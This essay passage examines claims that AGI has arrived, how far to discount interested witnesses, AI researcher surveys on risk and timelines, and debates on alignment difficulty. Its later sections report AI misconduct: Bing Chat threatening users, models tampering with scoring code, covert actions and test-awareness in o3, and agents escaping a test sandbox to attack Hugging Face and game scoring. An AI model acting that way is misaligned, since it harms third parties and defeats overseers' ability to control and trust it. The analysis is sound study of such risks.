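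Heaven went further and compared AGI to a conspiracy theory. In the passage reposted as leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, he argued that feeling the AGI differs from ordinary enthusiasm for the next big thing because computers and the internet existed when people promoted them, and AGI did not. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, told him that popular ideas about AGI involve "forms of magical thinking", a remark that HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) highlighted. That phrase reasonably describes a chant, but a group can have rituals and still be right about its subject. A claim that a model can do a particular job is also much easier to refute than a conspiracy theory.

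To find out which claim a speaker is making, one could ask what would make him withdraw it. If he would change his mind after seeing the model fail at ten similar tasks, he was judging the model. If only a flaw in his general picture of AI progress would change his mind, the model was more of a reminder of that picture. If he would stop saying it only when his friends did, his claim is probably very weak evidence about AI.

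### The unicorn in "Sparks"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They argued that one could reasonably view the model as an early and still incomplete AGI.

Their evidence came largely from hands-on trials. They reasoned that a model trained on so much text might already have seen any standard test, so they invented tasks it was unlikely to have met. The best known was to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. The model produced a crude but recognisable animal, and its drawings improved when the researchers repeated the request over a month while OpenAI was still refining the model. They also reported failures, particularly in planning. They admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal, and that it might not meet the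 standards of rigorous scientific evaluation.

This was mostly a judgement about capability, and a better one than most casual testers make. A program that only copied its training text would be unlikely to draw a passable unicorn in response to an odd request, so the drawing suggests that GPT-4 could combine what it had learned in new ways. But the researchers chose which examples to show, and a striking example doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Outsiders also could not repeat the trials on the same version of the model.

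Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised many such claims, objected that OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, so nobody outside could tell how new the tasks really were. He didn't have to deny that the model drew a unicorn to reject the inference that it had general intelligence. *Position* (2024), a paper that urges researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, argues that the search for AGI depends heavily on recognising something humanlike, and that academics are not free from the resulting biases. The observers of GPT-4 weren't independent either, since their employer had invested heavily in OpenAI.

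### Roose's column and Roose's app

Roose titled his March 2025 column "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I." He wrote that what was happening in AI "is bigger than most people understand", and predicted that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. His reasons included the models' steady improvement and alarm among people building them. He was therefore reporting a conviction, and much of his evidence for it was other people's testimony.

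*Q&A* (2025), an interview with Read in the Columbia Journalism Review, lists Ezra Klein, Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman as other prominent journalists writing in the same vein. These three and Roose are not four independent witnesses. Klein said that person after person from the AI laboratories and government had told him the same thing, and Newton co-hosted a podcast with Roose. If several columnists talk to the same few hundred insiders, their agreement mainly shows what those insiders believe.

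Read accepted much of the observation. In his newsletter he wrote that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022, that many people without a stake in the industry had found real uses for it, and that he used it himself to clean up transcripts. But he thought people could still be fooled by the form of AI output. He quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that early users had mistaken a chatbot's fluency for ability and that people were now doing the same with the authoritative format of AI-written research reports.

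Read's main objection was to the inference, because "A.G.I. is coming soon" could mean that a superintelligence is about to appear, that computers will take over office email, or that AI companies will stop losing money, and evidence for one of these may be no evidence for another. He also did not trust the insiders to say when AGI would arrive, because they had been whispering the same thing for years. He doubted that journalists who adopted the industry's vocabulary remained independent of it. When a journalist asks whether people are feeling the AGI, he told CJR, "You become part of the industry".

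In another essay from early 2025, Roose, who had never written a line of code, described using AI tools to build small apps, including one that suggested a packed lunch from a photograph of the fridge. This gave him a feeling of "A.I. vertigo" like the one he had when he first used ChatGPT. Marcus replied in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose* that programs for turning fridge photographs into recipes were already online, so the tool might have been reproducing something from its training data. He also argued that the first 80% of a solution is often easy and the last 20% extremely hard, and that someone who has never debugged a program will struggle to tell how much is left.

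That is a strong objection to treating the lunch app as evidence of general ability, although it doesn't show that the tool copied the app. Marcus also attacked Roose's independence. He complained that Roose's work read like marketing and that Roose and Newton had failed to challenge the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on their podcast.

Later Roose wrote that nobody could be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* conceded that narrow point but objected that he was using it to bring in larger claims. People can think AI is useful without accepting those claims. Read, for example, thought it was useful and still wanted journalists to drop the term AGI.

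### Shumer's Monday

More practical testimony spread after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Twyman reports secondhand in *AGI* that programmers spent the Christmas holiday trying it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and described astonishing results. One Anthropic researcher wrote that the model was as much AGI as he had ever hoped for, a judgment that depends on his hopes as well as on the model.

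In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, described this experience in an essay for people outside the industry. He opened by comparing the moment to February 2020, when few people had yet noticed the coronavirus. In the version Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he said he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He would describe an app in plain English and leave his computer for four hours. The AI would write tens of thousands of lines of code, open the app, click through it and fix the problems it found. When he tested the result, it was "usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he still had to guide the AI and make corrections.

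These observations about capability bear directly on Marcus's complaint of the year before, because Marcus had expected testing and repairing the program to be hard. However, Shumer did not say how many attempts he made or show the code. One randomised trial also found that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. Shumer's report makes it likely that the tools had improved a lot at building apps, but how often they failed is less clear.

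Shumer then inferred that law, finance, medicine and other professions would soon go through the same thing, and that no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term. But software is unusually easy for a machine to check. An AI can run an app to test whether a button works, but it has no similar way to test whether a judge will enforce a contract five years later. Shumer's evidence from law was a managing partner who compared AI to a team of associates and said that it improved every couple of months. This is relevant, but it is one man's impression, and partners who contact an AI entrepreneur for advice are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

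He also told readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Marcus would say that the last 20% takes longest. A few months of rapid improvement in app-building can't show which of them is right for every kind of work.

Nine days after Fortune printed Shumer's essay, Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing...*, called it viral. Shumer had already had to explain that he did not mean to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier agreed with him that AI could complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but they rejected his conclusions and his tone. They argued that if anyone can build an app from a few sentences, then AI gives ordinary people more power, and it is wrong to present it as something that a few companies are doing to everybody else.

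There is less conflict here than they supposed. A person can build anything he likes with a model and still have no say in what the next model will be or whether his employer replaces him with it. They said little about how many jobs AI would eliminate, so their reply is stronger against Shumer's mood than against his forecast. They did not question his independence, and they were advocates themselves, as both worked with the Abundance Institute and their proposals included laws to limit government restrictions on computing.

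### "You haven't used the latest one"

Shumer wrote that people who tried AI in 2023 or early 2024 and were unimpressed "were right", but that the tools had since changed beyond recognition. He added that most people were judging AI by free versions more than a year behind the paid ones. Newton had made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that sceptics focused on what AI did worst while its builders kept improving the best it could do.

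This is a good reply to anyone who denies the observation because of an old trial. A failure in 2023 is evidence about a 2023 model, and it becomes outdated quickly in such a fast-moving field. The same reply also weakens Marcus's prediction that errors in automatically written code would persist for decades, insofar as he based it on the tools of early 2025.

But it doesn't answer people who have used the new tools and draw a different conclusion. Read had used AI, Marcus cited working programmers who were frustrated by current coding tools, and Chilson and Frazier agreed with Shumer about what the tools could do. Shumer said that anyone who still thought AI was hitting a wall had not used current models, had an incentive to downplay them, or was relying on outdated experience. His list omits informed people who disagree in good faith.

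The deadline can also become absurdly short. Twyman quotes an OpenAI cofounder who said that people who had not kept up over the past thirty days had "a deprecated world view". A careful evaluation can easily take longer than that, so this standard favors first impressions over thorough tests.

### From feeling it to announcing it

In 2026 some people went from saying they felt AGI approaching to saying it had arrived. In January the venture capital firm Sequoia declared "AGI is here, now", as quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*. A comment article in the journal Nature soon reached a similar conclusion, but it defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can, so readers could dispute that standard or look for tasks the models failed. The investor Marc Andreessen relied on his own experience, saying that 99% of the time AI gave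 him a better answer than almost any expert he could reach, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. He did not explain how he judged the answers in fields where he would need an expert to check them.

The largest wave came with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

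The announcement had a serious observation behind it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that an AI has to work out without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Greg Kamradt, who heads the organisation behind the test, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. Much as Read had, the organisers accepted the observation but not the inference, saying that even a perfect score would not prove AGI because closed puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity. Siegler objected more to the term "AGI", which he thought had become a marketing term.

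Brockman's "spiritual concept" is closer to Sutskever's chant than to a test result. Brockman's claim about Astra is partly a judgement of what the model can do and partly a statement of what OpenAI has always been for. A puzzle score can support only the judgement of what the model can do.

### How much to discount an interested witness

Nearly all of these witnesses had something to gain. Shumer had spent six years building and investing in AI companies, and he invited readers to follow him for advice on new models. Sequoia and Andreessen invest in technology, Nvidia sells AI chips, and OpenAI has raised money on the promise of AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion and had AGI research as its stated purpose. Roose has less at stake, though his newsletter gave a publication date of 6 October 2026 for his book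 *The AGI Chronicles*. That date is long after his 2025 column, so the book is a weak reason to doubt what he wrote there.

A speaker's stake in a claim affects how strong the claim is as evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with no stake has a 60% chance of saying "AGI is here" if it is true and a 10% chance if it is not. The Bayes factor is 6, so a listener who began at 20% should move to 60%. An executive at a product launch might have a 95% chance of saying it if it is true and a 60% chance if it is not. The Bayes factor is then about 1.6, and the same listener should move only to about 28%. If a second executive just repeats the first, the listener should not update again.

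In 2025, Read pointed to an unusually direct motive for OpenAI to talk loosely about AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft allowed it to end the partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI, so such talk could help Altman in negotiations. Brockman said that by the Astra launch, the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. That removes one motive, but a company that needs investors still has many others.

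Testimony is stronger when it goes against the speaker's interest. Twyman mentions a Google engineer who wrote in January 2026 that Claude, a competitor's product, had solved in an hour a problem that had taken a year. Hinton's warnings about AI are also more credible because he left Google before making them. However, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who most loudly fear AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Even if their warnings had that effect, they may not have intended it.

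Critics of AI have interests too. Read told CJR that writers, illustrators and programmers oppose AI partly because it threatens their livelihoods, and his interviewer wondered whether journalists are sceptical of its abilities because they don't want it to be able to replace them. A novelist's claim that AI cannot write therefore deserves some of the scepticism due to an investor's claim that it can do everything.

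## Whether the new models changed views of alignment difficulty

Most people who said they felt the AGI were talking about what the models could do. Hinton, Bengio and others became more worried in 2023, but shorter timelines could account for much of that increase, so it does not necessarily mean that the new models had made alignment look harder.

### What a shorter timeline does by itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 and a 10% risk if it arrives, for a total risk of 5% by that date. If she raises the chance of arrival to 90% after a month of using GPT-4, her total risk rises to 9%, even though her view of alignment hasn't changed.

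The loss of preparation time can add a good deal more. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding a reliable method of alignment, as long as they haven't found one yet. That 3% expresses how hard the technical problem is. Suppose also that human-level AI causes a catastrophe a quarter of the time if it arrives before the method does, and never if it arrives afterwards. For AI that arrives in T years, the conditional risk is then

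25% × 0.97^T

If T is 30, this comes to 10%. If T is 12, it comes to about 17%, and with a 90% chance of arrival the total is about 16%, more than three times the original 5%. She still thinks researchers have a 3% chance each year of solving the technical problem, so it looks no harder to her than before.

The effect could also disappear. If alarm about GPT-4 attracted enough money and people to raise the yearly chance from 3% to 8%, the conditional risk after 12 years would be about 9%, slightly lower than at the start. Bengio's conclusion that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable leaves open how fast safety research will go.

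### What researchers said before and after ChatGPT

Hinton and Bengio are only two people, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked large samples of AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey finished before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey took place in October, seven months after GPT-4's release, so they give a rough before-and-after comparison.

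In 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences replied. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew on six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, 15% of those they contacted. They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 a year later. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by a single year. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 for that year, before the team cleaned the data again.)

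The forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing them came forward by one year on average. Researchers already expected many of these tasks fairly soon, so the dates had less room to move. Still, they seem to have changed their general outlook more than their expectations about particular tasks.

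One question comes close to measuring conditional risk directly. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

In another question, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, so a change in timelines should hardly affect the answer of someone who expects human-level AI eventually. The median was 5% in both years, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Other respondents answered a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, for which the median stayed at 10% and the mean fell from 20.5%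 to 19.4%.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that about 10% of invited researchers replied. The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

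*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provides an earlier baseline from a late-2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences. Its definition was easier to satisfy, since machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Even so, the forecast date was 2060, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

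| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | "Extremely bad", given HLMI (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment, general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 2060 | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

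### What a steady median can hide

In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed researchers' views of when advanced AI would arrive, but hardly changed their views of how dangerous it would be. The figures are too crude to support much more than that.

People tend to give probabilities like these as round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many of the answers around it change, or jump when relatively few do. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents gave 10% or more on each version of the extinction question. The median reaches 10% once half of respondents do, so it would double if about nine more people in a hundred gave 10% or more. The doubling of the median in 2024 therefore makes the change in views look larger than it was, and the small rise in the mean is a better guide to its size.

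The 2022 figure is also imprecise, because AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random subset of its respondents, and just 149 people answered the general extinction question that year. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The margin of error on the change in the mean from 2022 to 2023 is nearly four points either way, so the surveys could have missed a real rise of four points.

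Different people also answered each time. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four venues had changed the results, and found that researchers from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. But the average can stay stable while people move in opposite directions, which only shows up if the same people are asked again. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 respondents from 2016, whose predicted date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

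Wording also affects the answers a great deal. In 2023, respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation rather than every task, the date was 2116. The extinction answers were also inconsistent. The median probability was higher for extinction because people cannot control AI than for extinction caused by AI in general, even though the second includes the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and the choice of respondents among the main weaknesses of such surveys. If researchers keep their wording and sampling the same, both are more of a problem for the level of an estimate than for its change.

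*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that experts surveyed in 2014 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, on average, an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The December 2024 survey produced nearly identical figures. This similarity doesn't show that views stayed the same for ten years, because the two surveys had different respondents and defined HLMI differently.

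A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also notes that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

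That last fact is good evidence against the objection, but if people who have barely considered the subject say 5%, the number may often be shorthand for "small, but not negligible". Such an answer is unlikely to change when a new model comes out, because it wasn't based on an assessment of the models. Answers also vary widely around the median. In 2023 the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

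The surveys suggest that the typical researcher did not greatly raise their estimate of conditional risk after GPT-4. If most of them had gone from 5% to 30%, the 2023 survey would have shown it. There is also little sign of the preparation-time effect. The expected date came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but the answers about risk did not rise. Respondents may have thought that more people would now work on safety, or they may never have connected the two questions. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current pace and 38% chose faster.

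### How hard alignment looks beside other problems

AI Impacts has also asked about alignment more directly. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then said how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 36% said "harder" and 21% said "much harder". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 shares as 23% and 10%. The combined share rose from about a third to more than half.

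The comparison can't show how much ChatGPT changed researchers' views of alignment difficulty, because the two surveys are seven years apart, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and a good deal of published safety research came out in between. The difference may not reflect a change in those views at all, since respondents were comparing alignment with other problems in AI. In 2016, writing a coherent essay was one of those hard problems, and by 2023 a free chatbot could do it. Alignment could move up the ranking because other problems had become easier, even if every respondent thought it exactly as hard as before.

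Other answers from 2023 suggest moderate concern. Just over half of respondents called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. They also estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power, which is central to the argument for catastrophe. In 2023, 70% of respondents supported giving safety research a higher priority, and 72% did in the 2024 survey.

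### Respondents who came because they were worried

Risk estimates are much higher among people who work on catastrophic risk. In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, answered a survey before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

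Timelines probably explain little of the gap between the summit attendees' 25% and the researchers' 10%. Someone who expects AGI around 2033 and someone who expects it around 2042 both think it will very likely arrive before 2100, so most of the difference must lie in the conditional risk. This is unsurprising, because people who think the risk is large tend to be the ones who build careers on it and get invited to a summit on existential risk. They may also know more about the subject than the average researcher. Nobody asked this group the same questions in 2022, so its answers can't show that new models changed anyone's mind.

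Selection can strongly affect survey answers even when respondents aren't experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how attendees at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was already around 50% before the event.

### Whether GPT-4 answered an old worry

The surveys record researchers' beliefs, but GPT-4's behaviour was also evidence, and some people thought it made alignment look easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" imagines a machine that grants wishes literally. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. However many conditions you add, some way of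 granting the wish will violate one you forgot to mention. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality.

In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" that GPT-4 should have changed the minds of people who held this view. They had thought a large part of the problem was that nobody could write down a function that ranks outcomes as a sensible person would. GPT-4 could do roughly that. For example, it could correctly classify the exploding building as not a rescue. Developers could use such a model to evaluate another system's plans, or use its judgments as a training signal. A task that had looked extremely hard now seemed close to solved for ordinary situations, so Barnett thought that people who had stressed it should be more optimistic.

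Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the dispute had never been about whether AI would understand human values. Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" argues that a superintelligence would understand what people meant and that the hard part is making it act accordingly. Yudkowsky told Barnett that putting human values into a system's predictions is different from putting them into its preferences. On this account, the complexity of values mattered because it makes what developers must put into the preferences large and intricate.

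The texts support Yudkowsky and Bensinger's account of what they had claimed about superintelligent machines, which Barnett had conceded. His point was about a function that people could use while they still had control, and he seems to have found something the older arguments had not led readers to expect. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, argued that developers could not wait until an AI could understand their intentions before giving it the right goals, because by then it would resist having its goals changed. GPT-4 understood ordinary intentions quite well, and its makers could still retrain it. That removes one reason for expecting the first serious attempt to fail.

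It doesn't remove the other difficulties. If developers train a powerful system to get high ratings from a model like GPT-4, the system may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Even rare mistakes then matter far more than they would in conversation, because the training rewards the system for finding them. How much someone should have lowered their estimate of alignment difficulty therefore depends on what they had thought made alignment hard. People who had mainly feared that machines would take instructions too literally had good reason to worry less, and much more reason than people who had agreed with Bensinger since 2013.

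### Bing's threats

A month before GPT-4's release, another chatbot's behavior had seemed to support the opposite view. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft gave selected testers access to a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. Some of them soon posted conversations in which the chatbot was hostile. It told one user that he had "not been a good user" after he asked where to see a film and corrected it about the year. After Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published its confidential instructions, it called him a threat to its security and said its rules were more important than not harming him. Roose talked to it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", and it replied that it wanted to be free. Later it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

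Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and limited them to five questions. In March it disclosed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. So the chatbot that threatened von Hagen was running on an early version of the model that Barnett used as evidence that machines understand human values.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, collected the conversations under the title "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". He was right in the plain sense that Microsoft wanted a polite search assistant and, in some conversations, Bing Chat did not behave like one. The episode refutes the view that a large, experienced company would not release a chatbot that behaved this way.

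Bing's behaviour is weaker evidence about how hard alignment is. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built from closely related models, seldom behaved this way, so better training could evidently prevent most of it. The behaviour may mainly be the result of a company hurrying to release a product before its competitors. That haste is still a reason to raise estimates of the conditional risk, which depends on how careful developers are as well as on how hard the technical problem is.

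The conversations also don't show that the chatbot wanted anything. A language model continues a text in a plausible way, and many stories contain a machine that longs for freedom, so a question about a chatbot's shadow self can prompt a similar story. This explains Roose's conversation better than the argument about the film, where the user was only trying to find a cinema. In both cases, though, the chatbot only wrote text. Hostile text would be alarming if it came from a system with stable goals, but it is a sign of unreliability when the system is playing a role and might play the opposite one in the next conversation.

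### Models that know better

Both sides of the value-specification dispute can cite evidence from more recent models. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that some of the newest models cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored their work. METR then asked one of these models, OpenAI's o3, ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user intended, and it said no every time. The model understood what the user wanted and did something else, as Bensinger's title would suggest.

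Training can also use that understanding. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, published an experiment in which they trained o3 to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding a relevant fact from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4%. This approach depends on the model understanding rules written in ordinary language, so it lends some support to Barnett's optimism. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

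A much more serious case than Bing's came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to the summary of their findings in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game the scoring.

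Unlike Bing, which only wrote threats, these agents did real damage, and without any apparent hostility. They were pursuing a high score, much like the programs METR had caught cheating the year before, so the attack fits the old worry that machines will pursue a goal in ways their makers didn't intend. It is stronger evidence that alignment is hard than anything available in 2023, because it involved actions, large numbers of agents and one of the most experienced developers. As with Bing, though, part of the failure was carelessness. The agents were in a test of hacking ability that failed to contain them.

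Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article notes that people who predict an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and that incidents like this one brought their fears to the wider public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra weeks later, so news about what models could do and how they misbehaved came out almost together, and it is hard to tell which changed people's views.

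Safety researchers' statements that September have the same ambiguity. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). That resembles the median in the December 2024 survey, but the survey question had no deadline. His figure fits either view of how hard alignment is, because it also depends on how likely he thinks sufficiently powerful AI is to arrive within the decade. If he put that chance at 80%, his estimate of the risk if such AI arrived would be above 12%. If he put it at 40%, the estimate would be above 25%.

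## How large an update the evidence allowed

What a person expected beforehand limited how far she could change her mind about AI in 2023 without contradicting herself. This limit follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current credence should equal the average credence she expects to have later.

### Why the average cannot move

Let H be a hypothesis, and let E be something that may or may not happen, such as the release of a very impressive model. If H is true, it is true either with E or without it, so

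P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule will move to P(H given E) if E happens and to P(H given not E) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her two possible future credences, each weighted by the probability that she ends up with it. It has to equal the credence she has now. A little rearranging gives

P(E) × (rise if E happens) = P(not E) × (fall if it doesn't)

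If seeing a piece of evidence would make someone more confident of a hypothesis, not seeing it must make them less confident. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For example, a researcher who thought alignment looked harder after Bing's chatbot threatened people should have thought it looked at least slightly easier if the chatbot had stayed polite. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say, offhand, that he would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only a priori arguments for comfort, which the rule forbids.

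People often take the rule to mean that nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next update. Carlsmith corrects this with a newspaper. Suppose you are 99% sure that Trump has won an election, and you are about to open a paper that will tell you for certain. You should then be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise to 100%. You can't move there in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will drop all the way to zero:

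0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

The direction of the update is almost certain, but the average change is zero. Someone who misses this can become overconfident. Carlsmith imagines a person who watches a candidate rise in the polls until she is 95% sure that he will win, then reads a tweet that tells people to "just update all the way, bro" and goes to 100%. She has ignored the 5% chance that he loses, which was the only reason her estimate was below 100%.

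Evidence usually moves people towards what they already think likely. Carlsmith gives the example of a scientist who doesn't believe in God. Each moment that God doesn't visibly appear to her is slight evidence for her view, so she should expect to become slightly more confident in it over her lifetime. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over the years. If they expect to become more frightened, their current estimate may be too low.

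### Two limits on a rise

The last term in the formula for P(H) cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E), and therefore

P(H given E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If someone expected a release with probability q, seeing it can multiply her credence in any hypothesis by at most 1/q. A release she thought 90% likely can raise a credence of 10% to at most about 11%, while one she thought 5% likely could multiply a small credence by up to 20. She reaches the limit only if she thought the hypothesis could not be true without the release.

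A second limit covers everything a person might ever see. Suppose her credence in H is now p, and let F be the event that it someday reaches k times p. Whenever that happens, she will believe H with a probability of at least kp, so P(H given F) is at least kp. Putting F in place of E in the inequality gives kp ≤ p / P(F), and so

P(F) ≤ 1/k

The chance that a credence ever grows k-fold is at most 1/k. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 50% chance that her estimate ever reaches 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it ever reaches 10%.

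The second limit fixes a weakness in the first. If E is the exact wording of PaLM's explanation of Hinton's joke, P(E) is tiny and the first limit allows nearly any update. But many other explanations would have impressed Hinton just as much. The second limit uses the probability that any of these, or anything else with the same effect on him, would occur.

These limits are hardest on people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Carlsmith points out that anyone with this number should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that takes it above 0.2%. If she also thinks it more likely than not that the next model will be very impressive, then that model shouldn't move her above 0.00004%. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous and doubted that estimating AI risk made sense at all, which Carlsmith suspects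 is the more important disagreement.)

A critic might keep her probability of AI catastrophe below one in a thousand because no journal like Nature has published the argument for it. Carlsmith asks her how likely such a paper is in the next ten years. If she says 10%, and its publication would raise her estimate above 1%, then her estimate should already be above 0.1 × 1%, which is one in a thousand.

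The same holds at the other extreme. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists an estimate of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. That leaves a 0.01% chance that things turn out well, which would have to grow a hundredfold for his estimate to fall to 99%. So he should be at least 99% sure that his estimate will never fall that far.

People with consistent beliefs can still make large updates. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. That is about a fivefold increase, so he should have given it at most a 19% chance beforehand. Events with a 19% chance are common, so these two numbers alone don't prove that his estimates were inconsistent.

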